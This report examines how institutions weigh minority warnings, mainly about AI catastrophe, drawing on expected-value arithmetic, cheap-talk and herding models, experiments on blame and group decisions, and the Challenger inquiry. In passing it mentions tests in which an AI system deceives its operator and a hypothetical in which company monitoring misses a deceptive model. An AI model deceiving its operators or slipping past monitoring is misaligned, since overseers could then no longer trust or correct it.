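Suppose a government can buy a measure that costs C and completely prevents a loss of L. If the probability of the disaster is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the measure is worth buying when p is greater than C/L. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 200, the threshold is 0.5%.

In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among domain experts, which is above that threshold, and 0.38% among superforecasters, which is below it. For a cost of 1, the measure saves 6 on average at 3% but only 0.76 at 0.38%. The two groups would therefore give a minister opposite advice even if they agreed on what the measure costs and how bad the disaster would be. A minister who trusted the superforecasters and declined to act would have applied the rule correctly, even if the disaster then happened.

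But the minister can combine the two groups' forecasts. Weighting the superforecasters' forecast at 95% and the experts' at 5% gives a probability of 0.51%, just enough to justify the measure.

The threshold rises if the measure only partly works. A measure that halves the risk is worth taking if the risk is above 1%, but one that removes a tenth of it is worth taking only if the risk is above 5%, which is higher than either group's forecast. Nobody knows how much safety testing, licensing or a pause would reduce the risk from AI, so an official can accept the 3% forecast and still reject a pause as ineffective. Some measures might increase the risk, for instance if the more careful companies slowed down and a less careful one overtook them.

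Disagreement about the cost and the loss matters just as much. If a pause delayed useful medicines and the true cost was 10, the threshold would be 5%. If instead the cost stayed the same but the loss included all future generations and was a hundred times larger, the threshold would fall to 0.005%, and even the superforecasters' estimate would be 76 times the threshold. The rule becomes unusable if the loss is treated as infinite, because any probability above zero would then justify any expense, and the institution would have to follow whoever made the most extreme claim.

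The forecast and the measure have to cover the same period. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' 3% comes to about 0.04% a year. A government that had to pay the full cost every year would not find the measure worthwhile on that forecast, but it would on Marcus Williams's forecast of 70% within three years. The rule also assumes that the government must act now or not at all. Waiting for better evidence is sensible if the measure will still work later, but people who fear a rapid automation of AI research doubt that it will.

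### The base rate of true warnings

An institution also has to consider how often similar warnings prove correct. Suppose it receives 1,000 dissenting warnings, 50 of them true, and its staff screen them all. The screen passes 80% of the true warnings and 10% of the false ones.

| | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Warnings the screen passes | 40 | 95 | 30% |
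| Warnings the screen rejects | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

Although this screen is good, about 70% of the warnings the institution heeds are false alarms. The institution pays for 135 responses and prevents 40 disasters, so it gains if each disaster costs more than about 3.4 times as much as a response. If a disaster costs ten times as much, the institution spends 135 units to avoid 400 units of losses, where one unit is the cost of a response. A long list of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that an institution has been too credulous.

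If a disaster costs 200 times as much as a response, the same arithmetic also favors acting on the rejected warnings, because 865 responses would prevent ten disasters that together cost as much as 2,000 responses. That conclusion is hard to accept, and it assumes that the thousandth response costs no more than the first. In practice, staff run out of time, measures interfere with one another, and the public stops listening. A second check is usually a better use of money than a full response. An independent check of the same quality as the first would pass 32 true warnings and nine or ten false ones, so 77% of the warnings that passed both checks would be true.

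Nobody knows what numbers to put in the table for AI. If only ten of the 1,000 warnings were true, the same screen would pass eight true ones and 99 false ones, and 7.5% of the heeded warnings would be correct. The estimated share of true warnings depends on which past warnings an official counts as similar to a warning about AI. Warnings about new technologies in general could have a very different base rate from warnings by engineers about products they had built themselves.

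The screen may also fail to separate true warnings from false ones, because officials who judge warners by seniority or manner may be selecting on traits unrelated to accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 warnings are true, a screen that passes 10% of both true and false warnings lets through five true ones and 95 false ones, which is no better than drawing lots. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes the common mistake of relying on whatever information is closest to hand and neglecting the base rate. An institution can also make the opposite mistake of treating a low base rate as a reason not to read the evidence for a particular warning.

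### Experts whom nobody can check

So far the audience has taken the expert's stated probability as sincere. In *Cassandra's Curse* (2021), the economist Philippe Colo considers an audience that has reason to doubt it. He starts from the story of Cassandra, the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. Cassandra cares about the whole city, while her brother Paris also cares about keeping Helen. Paris knows that Cassandra would want Helen sent away even if the danger were moderate, so he assumes that she is exaggerating, and a truthful warning has no effect on him.

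Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending the message and the recipient cannot verify it. The recipient can therefore only consider what the sender would gain from being believed.

Colo's formal example is climate change. Each of N contributors chooses how much to emit. Each gains from their own emissions, but all emissions harm everyone. The severity of the harm lies between a low value a and a high value b, and the contributors initially consider every value in that range equally likely. An expert who wants the best total outcome for the group learns the true severity and sends a public message. The contributors then choose their emissions separately.

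Each contributor weighs only the harm to themselves, while the expert counts the harm to all N contributors. Even a well-meaning expert has a reason to exaggerate, because emissions reach the level that is best for the group only if each contributor acts as if the severity were N times its true value.

Suppose severity can range from 1 to 9 and there are five contributors, who expect a severity of 5 on average before hearing from the expert. If the true severity is 1, the expert wants them to act as if it were 5, which they already do. If it is any higher, the expert wants them to be more afraid than they are. The expert therefore never gains by reassuring them, and they know it. Since they would expect to hear "the danger is severe" in any case, they learn nothing from hearing it and keep their original estimate. In general, the expert cannot convey any information once the number of contributors,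 N, is at least ½(1 + b/a), where a and b are the lowest and highest possible severities. In this example, that threshold is five.

With fewer contributors, the expert may be able to convey whether the severity is in a higher or lower range, but never its exact value. Colo proves that even this is impossible, with as few as two contributors, when damage rises no faster than the square of emissions. This leaves everyone worse off, including the contributors, who would do better on average if they could believe the expert. Colo thinks real climate scientists generally tell the truth, but an audience that cannot check what an expert says cannot tell a truthful one from a strategic one.

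*Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) extends the result to a wider class of harms. Communication is most likely to fail when there are many contributors, each suffers little from the damage, and the range of possible damage is narrow. An audience that already expects little harm is also harder to inform. As evidence that people do reason about motives, the paper cites experiments by Arthur Lupia in which a source's perceived expertise and perceived conflict of interest predicted its credibility, and political affiliation added nothing once those two were accounted for. The experiments support that part of the model, but they don't show that people disbelieve climate scientists for the reason the model gives.

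Several of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, and the possible harm ranges from slight to total. If severity could range from 1 to 99, the formula would guarantee failure only with 50 or more contributors. Colo makes a similar point about climate change, where a wide range of severe outcomes could allow some information to reach a small group. The prospects are worse for a warning addressed to millions of users or investors, who each have little influence on the outcome.

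Outsiders can check part of what AI experts say by rerunning a test in which an AI system deceives its operator, or by scoring a capability forecast when its date arrives. But the claim that such behaviour will lead to catastrophe remains close to cheap talk. The cheap-talk model also assumes a single expert who knows the truth, whereas AI has many experts who disagree and are unsure. Some of the best informed work for the companies whose conduct is in question.

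The model assumes an audience whose interests differ from the expert's. With only one contributor, the expert and the listener want the same thing, so the expert has no reason to exaggerate. A government that cared about everyone's welfare and could control AI development by itself would therefore not have this reason to distrust the expert. A government competing with other states would, because it would bear the full burden of its own restraint but share the benefit with its rivals.

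### Forecasters who protect their reputations

A minority forecast may never reach the institution because the people who hold it have more to lose than to gain by stating it. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about how the labour market judges them can rationally copy other managers and ignore substantial information of their own. In the model, as Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) describe it in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, there are two managers, and neither they nor their employers know whether either is able. An able manager receives real evidence about an investment, while one who is not able receives noise. If both are able, they see the same evidence, so they are either both right or both wrong. The second manager sees the first manager's decision before deciding, and the employers judge both after the outcome.

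Some invented numbers show why the second manager copies. Let each manager have an even chance of being able, let able managers be right 80% of the time, and let the rest be right half the time. If employers take each decision as an honest report of the evidence, they will put the chance that the second manager is able at:

| The second manager... | and proves right | and proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
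| agrees with the first | 65% | 46% |
| disagrees with the first | 53% | 13% |

A mistake ruins a manager's reputation if made alone but does little damage if others made it too, because able people sometimes receive the same misleading evidence. Even a dissenter who proves right earns less credit than someone who was right along with others, since the disagreement suggests that at least one of the two lacks ability. Suppose a second manager's evidence contradicts the first's, and each is equally likely to be right. Employers' estimate of the chance that the second manager is able will then average 33% if he disagrees with the first and 56% if he agrees. Employers who realise that he would copy in any case will learn nothing from the agreement and leave their estimate at 50%, which is still better for him than 33%. Any later managers also copy the first, so the others' evidence goes unused.

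In a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers may herd even when their evidence is independent. Scharfstein and Stein had thought that herding required able managers to make the same mistakes, but this is true only in a special case. If one outcome already looks somewhat more likely than the other, the second manager may copy the first, and herding is certain in a long enough sequence of managers. An institution therefore can't rule out herding by choosing experts who work from different data.

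People may also copy one another without any concern for reputation. In the cascade model that Bikhchandani and Sharma describe, investors decide one after another and can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Once one option leads by two choices, the next person does best to choose it whatever their own evidence suggests, and so does everyone after that. If each person's evidence is right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong option 43% of the time, only slightly less than the 45% for one person deciding alone. Such a consensus rests on very little information, so a small piece of public news can overturn it.

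AI researchers publish their arguments as well as their conclusions, which makes a pure cascade less likely. The reputational incentive is a more plausible explanation, and it can work in either direction. Talk of self-improving AI is ordinary in frontier companies but disreputable in parts of academia, so concern for reputation could silence optimists in the companies and pessimists in academia. Famous researchers may be somewhat protected from this pressure. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compares award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability. It presents a model in which people with strong reputations herd less because they trust their own evidence more and a bad outcome harms them less. If the same is true in AI, an institution that hears dissent only from celebrated scientists should not assume that junior staff agree with the majority.

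In the table, employers eventually judge a forecast whether it proves right or wrong, but no employers would survive an extinction to do so. Someone who warns of extinction when the majority is reassuring can therefore be seen as wrong or not yet right, but never as right. This gives people a reason to stay silent even if they think the danger is considerable. The experiments on fear of blame in the next section test whether people behave this way. However, warnings can also bring attention and money, which gives some forecasters a reason to make bolder claims than their evidence supports.

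### When a spectacular success is a bad sign

Institutions often look for a dissenter who has been right before. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information will seldom predict one. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals make such predictions more often, so they also make more of the ones that come true.

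In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, five end in a surprise. A careful forecaster predicts two surprises and gets one right, while a reckless forecaster predicts 30 and gets four right. The reckless forecaster has more famous successes, but has made 27 mistakes (26 false alarms and one missed surprise) to the careful forecaster's five.

Denrell and Fang report that data from two laboratory experiments fit this pattern. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) linked the wild predictions in the laboratory to personality. He said that people remember those who make such predictions for their successes, even though they are the worst predictors on average.

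The field data come from the Wall Street Journal's survey of about 50 economists. As Keohane recounts, Denrell and Fang analyzed forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with a better record on extreme outcomes had a worse record overall. The economist who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six, had an average forecast error of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others. Sung Won Sohn came first in the survey after raising his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005, partly because a manufacturer had told him it could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

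A hostile post on the blog Daily Speculations gives the correlation between success at predicting extreme outcomes and average error as 0.53. It objects that three years is a short period, and that people who often stray far from the average will have large errors because of how the measure is constructed. The first objection is fair. The second partly restates the finding, though it does mean that the correlation does little to explain why some economists made extreme forecasts. The correlation also leaves room for exceptions, since it accounts for only about 28% of the variation in error.

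Interest rates and inflation in those years also differed from AI. When outcomes stay close to what most people expect, bold forecasts tend to be less accurate. AI capabilities have repeatedly exceeded consensus forecasts, which favoured bolder forecasters. Denrell's remark that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" is therefore too strong as a general rule.

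A forecaster with poor accuracy can still be a useful source of warnings. Suppose each of the five surprises in the earlier example is a disaster that costs 15 units, and preventing it costs 1. An institution that acts on the reckless forecaster's 30 warnings spends 30 and saves 60, a net gain of 30. One that acts on the careful forecaster's two warnings spends 2 and saves 15, a net gain of 13. Acting on all 100 questions would lose money, because it would spend 100 to save 75. Denrell and Fang's measure of accuracy penalises errors by their size, while an institution has to consider what each kind of error costs.

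### Forecasters with many scored predictions

Denrell and Fang's result matters most when an institution knows a forecaster for one or two successes. The remedy is to count all of that person's other predictions. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated outcomes scattered around zero. One forecaster makes the best use of the available evidence, one always predicts the average, and an "extremist" has the same evidence as the first but adds 2.5 to every prediction.

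| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of the evidence | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster is by far the worst overall, yet appears the best to anyone who checks forecasts only after extreme events. Forecasters who know they will be judged this way have a reason to predict calamity every time. An Italian court gave them another reason in 2012, when it sentenced six scientists and an official to prison after they failed to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake. The supreme court did not confirm the scientists' acquittal until 2015.

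*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) advises evaluators to group forecasts by what the forecaster predicted and check the outcomes in each group. If someone has given a 10% chance to 200 events, about 20 should have happened. Lerch and colleagues also recommend scoring rules that put more weight on extreme outcomes without letting forecasters gain by exaggerating.

Counting a forecaster's failed bold predictions as well as the successful ones can reverse a judgment about whether the forecaster has real insight. Suppose one forecaster in 100 has real insight and gets half of all bold predictions right, while the others get 5% right by luck. After one success, the chance that a forecaster has real insight is only about 9%. After two successes in two attempts it is 50%, and after three in three it is 91%. But if the three successes came from 20 attempts, it is below 0.02%.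 These figures assume that the predictions are independent. Successive forecasts about AI often are not, because one underlying trend can make a dozen come true together.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors are in a better position than the economists whom Denrell and Fang describe, because they graded a whole set of predictions, including the misses. Kokotajlo's later predictions are also a fairer test than the 2021 essay that made him well known, since nobody singled him out for their success.

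## Experiments on people who warn and groups that listen

If reputation matters as much as the herding models assume, some people who see a danger will keep quiet about it. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested this in ten studies with 5,342 participants, including members of the public in the United States and China, elected local officials, AI researchers, judges and lawyers. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large dangers because they expected to be blamed if nothing happened.

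In the first study, 397 Americans imagined they were experts on biological risk who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions. If it killed two million, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives on average for $100,000 each, so the recommendation is easy to defend. But there was a 95% chance that the money would turn out to be wasted.

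Half the participants expected the public to know who had warned them, and half expected to remain anonymous. On a seven-point scale of willingness to warn, the named group averaged 4.56 and the anonymous group 5.25. The named group also worried more about blame (4.12 against 2.90). Anonymity reduced worry more than it increased willingness to warn, and even the named group was, on average, slightly more willing than unwilling to warn. However, warning is easier in a questionnaire, where it has no consequences.

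Another study tested whether people were especially reluctant to warn about unlikely dangers. In it, 539 Americans imagined a storm. Some read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and the others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was about a million either way. Participants rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to issue a warning anonymously. Those who read about the unlikely storm were more willing (3.67 against 3.24), and Chinese participants were more willing than Americans for both storms. Elected officials also said they would be more willing to sign a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue when the threat was unlikely, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

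The study closest to AI risk surveyed 500 authors from leading machine-learning conferences. It asked them to imagine two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. They worried more about being criticized for warning of the severe risk (3.56 against 2.96). Because the case was imagined, the result does not show how many researchers have withheld a warning. But it is consistent with researchers' forecasts. The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, and so would expect a public warning of catastrophe to look mistaken 19 times out of 20.

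*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about fears that the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole and destroy the Earth, infers from physicists' incentives that they were probably afraid to object. A physicist whose objection had no effect would become "a laughingstock" if nothing happened, and one who stopped the project would be blamed for ruining it whether or not the danger was real. But the collider has since run for years without any such disaster, and an institution can't tell from experts' silence whether they fear for their careers or see no danger.

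The fear of blame has some basis. Caviola's team found that people, including judges and lawyers, thought a decision to warn was less justified when the danger did not materialise. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. But *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* reports that people overestimate how much their reputation suffers when they are wrong in public. That work concerns scientists whose findings did not hold up. People who recommend costly precautions may have better reason to worry, because few of those scientists had persuaded anyone to spend billions of dollars.

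### What makes it easier to warn

People were more reluctant to warn when they would be alone in warning and when the risk was speculative, with no objective evidence for it. Both conditions apply to many dissenters who forecast an AI catastrophe. Someone who warns that AI will escape human control has to ask others to trust a chain of argument, whereas an astronomer who warns of an asteroid can show it to them.

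Participants were much more willing to warn if somebody else had already done so. In a simulation, Caviola and colleagues showed that this can set off a series of warnings. People who think the danger very likely, or who care little about their reputation, speak first and make it safer for others to follow. An institution will therefore tend to hear the most extreme estimates first, and may wrongly assume that everyone who is concerned shares them. A joint letter can later bring out people who already privately gave the danger a 5% chance. It can also attract people who sign because their colleagues did, and the institution can't tell the two groups apart from the list of names.

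People worried about AI can be embarrassed by even the suspicion of a past false alarm. The essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* describes questions about whether AI safety advocates had raised a false alarm over an earlier GPT model. The author used to reply that they knew of no such case, but came to regret that answer because it implied that even one mistaken warning would be shameful. If a 5% probability is enough to justify a warning, most warnings should turn out to be false alarms, and a group of experts that has never raised one has probably warned too rarely.

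When a danger did not materialise, participants blamed the person who had warned them less, and trusted them more, if the warning had said how likely the danger was. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn similarly found that people are more likely to trust and obey weather warnings that include a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Weather forecasters have an advantage over people who forecast extinction, because the public can compare hundreds of weather forecasts with what happened.

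*Crying wolf* recommends systems that let experts warn anonymously. In a summary of the work, Caviola suggests publishing the expert's estimate, arguments, evidence and qualifications, and perhaps the type of organisation they work for, but not their name. The experiments show that anonymity makes people more willing to warn, but participants in the first study were assured that decision-makers would take the warning seriously with or without a name. Real officials may distrust an unnamed source because they cannot look up the person's past forecasts or financial interests. A trusted intermediary could check both and vouch for the expert. Colleagues in a small field might still recognise the expert from the argument.

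Caviola also suggests that institutions regularly ask every expert to list the risks they see, including speculative ones, with an estimate for each. An expert who answers a routine question is less exposed than one who raises an alarm unprompted. None of the ten studies tested this, but it would be easy to try and would not require anonymity.

### How a minority changes minds

A warning that reaches a group still has to influence people who disagree with it. The classic experiment on this question is by Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969). They showed blue slides to groups of six, in which two members were confederates of the experimenters and called the slides green. Some pairs of confederates did so every time, others only two thirds of the time. Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment in 1976 and added groups in which four confederates faced two real participants. Butera, Falomir-Pichastor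 and colleagues (2016), in *Minority Influence*, give the share of answers in which the real participants said "green":

| Confederates | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, always "green" | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Minority, sometimes "green" | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Majority, always "green" | not tested | 40.16% |
| Majority, sometimes "green" | not tested | 12.07% |
| None | 0.25% | 1.22% |

A consistent minority had only about a quarter as much influence as a consistent majority, and about nine in ten answers remained "blue". A minority that wavered had almost no influence.

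Participants then sorted colours between blue and green on their own. Those who had faced the consistent minority started calling the colours green sooner than the control group. In 1976 no other condition, including the consistent majority, had this effect. Moscovici concluded that people go along with a majority in public without changing their minds, whereas a minority can change what people privately think even while they openly reject its view.

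Later attempts to confirm this theory had mixed results. In 1980 Moscovici and Personnaz asked people about the afterimage they saw once a blue slide had gone. An afterimage has the complementary colour, so it is yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. After hearing a minority call the slide green, participants reported afterimages closer to red-purple, as if the slide had come to look greener. Doms and Van Avermaet repeated the experiment and got the same shift with a majority. Martin, in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, used an unambiguous slide and found shifts that could be explained more simply by participants looking at it more carefully. Again it made no difference whether a minority or a majority had disagreed with them. Disagreement probably makes people look again, but these experiments don't show that a minority has a special power to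 convert them.

A meta-analysis that Wendy Wood and others published in 1994 supports part of Moscovici's theory. According to *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996), majorities had more influence than minorities when people answered the disputed question directly, even in private. The difference disappeared on indirect private measures, which ask about something related to the dispute. They think people avoid answers that would place them on the side of a deviant minority, but don't notice when an answer to an indirect question does this. An official might reject a forecast that AI will escape human control but later support more money for safety tests. A dissenter who looked only for open agreement would miss that influence, and the institution's minutes would not record it.

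The way a minority states its position also affects how people respond. In experiments by Gabriel Mugny on issues such as ecology, a minority that declared itself "rather" in favour of some positions usually won more open agreement than one that was "absolutely" in favour of all of them. Very rigid minorities sometimes pushed people further away. The advice to a dissenter is therefore to keep the same position but leave room for qualification, which suits anyone who forecasts in probabilities.

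In another of Mugny's experiments, participants judged the length of lines. A minority influenced their private judgements but not their public ones. When participants learned that the task involved optical illusions, the private influence disappeared too. They now had a ready explanation for the minority's answer and no reason to check it. A majority, however, gained influence under the same conditions.

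### Facts that only one member holds

Some dissenters disagree with a group because they know something the others do not. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, problems whose best answer depends on facts scattered among the group's members. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good and six bad, so A is better. But each judge knows all of A's bad points and all of B's good points, and only two of A's good points and two of B's bad ones.

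| | A: good | A: bad | B: good | B: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each judge knows | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| What the three know together | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Each judge reasonably prefers B. If they simply vote, B wins unanimously. They will discover the mistake only if they share what each of them alone knows.

Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups seldom pool information that only some members hold. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best option. Only 18% did when the information formed a hidden profile, meaning it was divided so that no member could identify the best option alone. Lu, Yuan and McLeod later combined 65 such studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites their main result, that groups are eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone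 has all the information.

Part of the reason is that a fact has more chances to be mentioned when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. In a group of three, a fact that everyone knows will come up 66% of the time, and a fact that only one member knows will come up 30% of the time. In a group of eight, the chance rises to 94% for the shared fact but stays at 30% for the other. In hidden-profile studies, larger groups tend to talk for longer and cover more of the shared information, but they do not necessarily bring out more of what only one person knows. Adding members to an expert panel may therefore make its discussion more repetitive. Repetition does further harm if people treat an argument they have heard four times as stronger than one they have heard once.

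Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and groups often start bargaining over preferences before discussing the evidence. In one experiment, a group whose members all favoured the same candidate told one another whom they preferred and finished without exchanging any other information.

An advisory panel on AI could easily face a hidden profile. All its members will have read the published test results, but perhaps only one knows that a company's monitoring missed an incident, and only one other knows that the company's staff routinely switch the monitoring off. Each fact looks minor by itself, but together they could justify a warning that nobody on the panel would have given before the meeting.

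### Authentic dissent and the devil's advocate

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups solve hidden profiles, but it did not. Groups split between two wrong options found the right one 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that began in agreement. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) ran a better test of the idea two decades later, in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They had 135 groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. As in the example of candidates A and B, the distribution of facts made the best candidate look mediocre to each member. Participants studied their information and wrote down their own choice before joining a group.

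| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Different candidates, one of them right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row is the surprising one. No member of these groups had wanted the best candidate, so they could find that person only by talking. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that began in agreement talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. Evidently, even a mistaken dissenter can be useful by making the others explain themselves. In the third row, picking one member's favourite at random would have given the right answer a third of the time, so the discussion must have helped there too.

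The evidence that a wrong dissenter helps is not very strong. If just one more of the 28 unanimous groups had chosen correctly, the difference between the first two rows would no longer have been statistically significant. *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) reports an earlier experiment in which groups chose among three candidates for a professorship. Groups with a lone dissenter exchanged more information than unanimous groups did, whether the dissenter was right or wrong, but they chose the right candidate only 5% of the time, compared with 0% for unanimous groups. Groups in which all three members disagreed chose the right candidate 50% of the time, but because there were only three candidates, one member of each of these groups had necessarily preferred the right one from the start.

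The benefit of a correct dissenter is much clearer, though dissent may not account for all of it. The experimenters could not randomly assign people to be right. Participants who preferred the best candidate had seen that person's merits despite misleading information, and some of them may have been better judges than the other participants.

Managers who have no dissenter sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a minority who believed what they said with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the first kind agreed with the assigned position and that the second did not, but they did not know what the third believed. The authentic minority led participants to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. In an earlier study,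 a devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

Oddly, even the devil's advocate known to believe the assigned position did worse. Perhaps people discount an argument when they know someone was told to make it. Participants in this line of research usually respond to dissent individually and do not have to reach a joint decision, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cautioned that the two situations may differ.

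In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. The paper therefore recommends the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. The benefit may shrink when the best option is more deeply hidden. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, calls the research on devil's advocates mixed and concludes that they help groups far less than authentic dissenters do.

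Real disagreement and a devil's advocate may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied whether groups of three would keep putting money into a failing course of action. The tendency was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps members who already had doubts felt freer to voice them because someone had been assigned to object. If so, an institution would have reason to give the role to someone who holds the minority forecast, or at least to include such a person in the discussion.

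### From student groups to expert bodies

Most participants in the group experiments were students who met once, for an hour or two, and had little at stake. In the pilot experiment, members of successful groups entered a draw for CD vouchers. They also knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them had information the others lacked. A committee on AI risk usually can't be sure of either. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) reports a meta-analysis of 72 studies in which groups performed better on problems with a correct answer than when they sought a consensus of opinion.

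A dissenter can also prove the point when the question has a correct answer. Once the group had shared all the facts about the pilots, anyone could count them. The experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed about extinction, so missing facts were probably not their main difficulty. The hidden-profile results apply better to narrower questions where different people may know different parts of the answer, such as whether a company's monitoring would catch a deceptive model. A panel could make progress on those questions even if its members still disagreed about catastrophe.

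Unlike students judging imaginary pilots, experts also have careers to protect. In interviews for *Public backlash against science communicators*, every participant described or suspected cases of scientists censoring themselves. Some scientists had left contested topics altogether, others had turned down particular media requests, and a number later returned. Some participants also thought that the most visible scientists are those most willing to put up with hostility. If so, an institution that learns about minority forecasts from the news will hear mainly from unusually combative people, and may mistake their temperament for a feature of the forecast.

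These experiments therefore probably understate how hard it is to dissent in a real institution. They may also understate how well experts can judge an unpopular argument, since experts know the subject and have time to read. None of the group experiments put senior specialists in a room with a colleague whose forecast threatened their published work. Still, an expert body could easily copy one part of the pilot experiment by having its members write down their forecasts before they meet. The chair would then know who disagrees and could ask them why before the group settles on an answer.

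## Inquiries into warnings that were ignored and warnings that were wrong

Official inquiries record how experienced people with careers at stake have handled real warnings. Two of the most thorough examined correct warnings that were ignored before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08. Governments seldom investigate false alarms, but there are also detailed records of two American episodes from 1976, a vaccination campaign and an assessment of Soviet forces.

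### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second as a backup. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA by teleconference not to launch in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, later questioned the main participants.

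Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's specialist on the seals, argued that cold would slow them. Cold hardens the ring and thickens the grease around it. He compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. In bench tests the backup ring had stayed in contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but was less likely to seal after that. If the primary ring took too long to seat, both might fail.

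Boisjoly's best evidence came from a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the lowest of any flight. When he inspected the recovered boosters, he found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. The forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). But someone on the call pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight launched at 75°F (24°C). He answered that the damage on the cold flight was much worse. When the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rings spring back into shape.

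Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Thiokol's staff then left the call for what was meant to be five minutes and stayed off for half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol recommended a launch.

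Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had somehow ended up trying to prove that it was not. This reversal decided the outcome because nobody knew how the rings would behave at 26°F, and under the usual rule that ignorance would have stopped the launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, remarked that the engineers could never have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them held on the day. At most, someone could have estimated the probability of failure, but neither side did.

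The flight records supported a stronger argument than the one Boisjoly made. People on the call had compared only the flights with damaged rings, and because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, it seemed unrelated to temperature. When the Rogers Commission counted every flight, it found damage on three of the 20 launched with rings at 66°F or above, and on all four launched at 63°F or below. A researcher who studies only disasters makes a similar mistake by leaving out the warnings that weren't followed by one.

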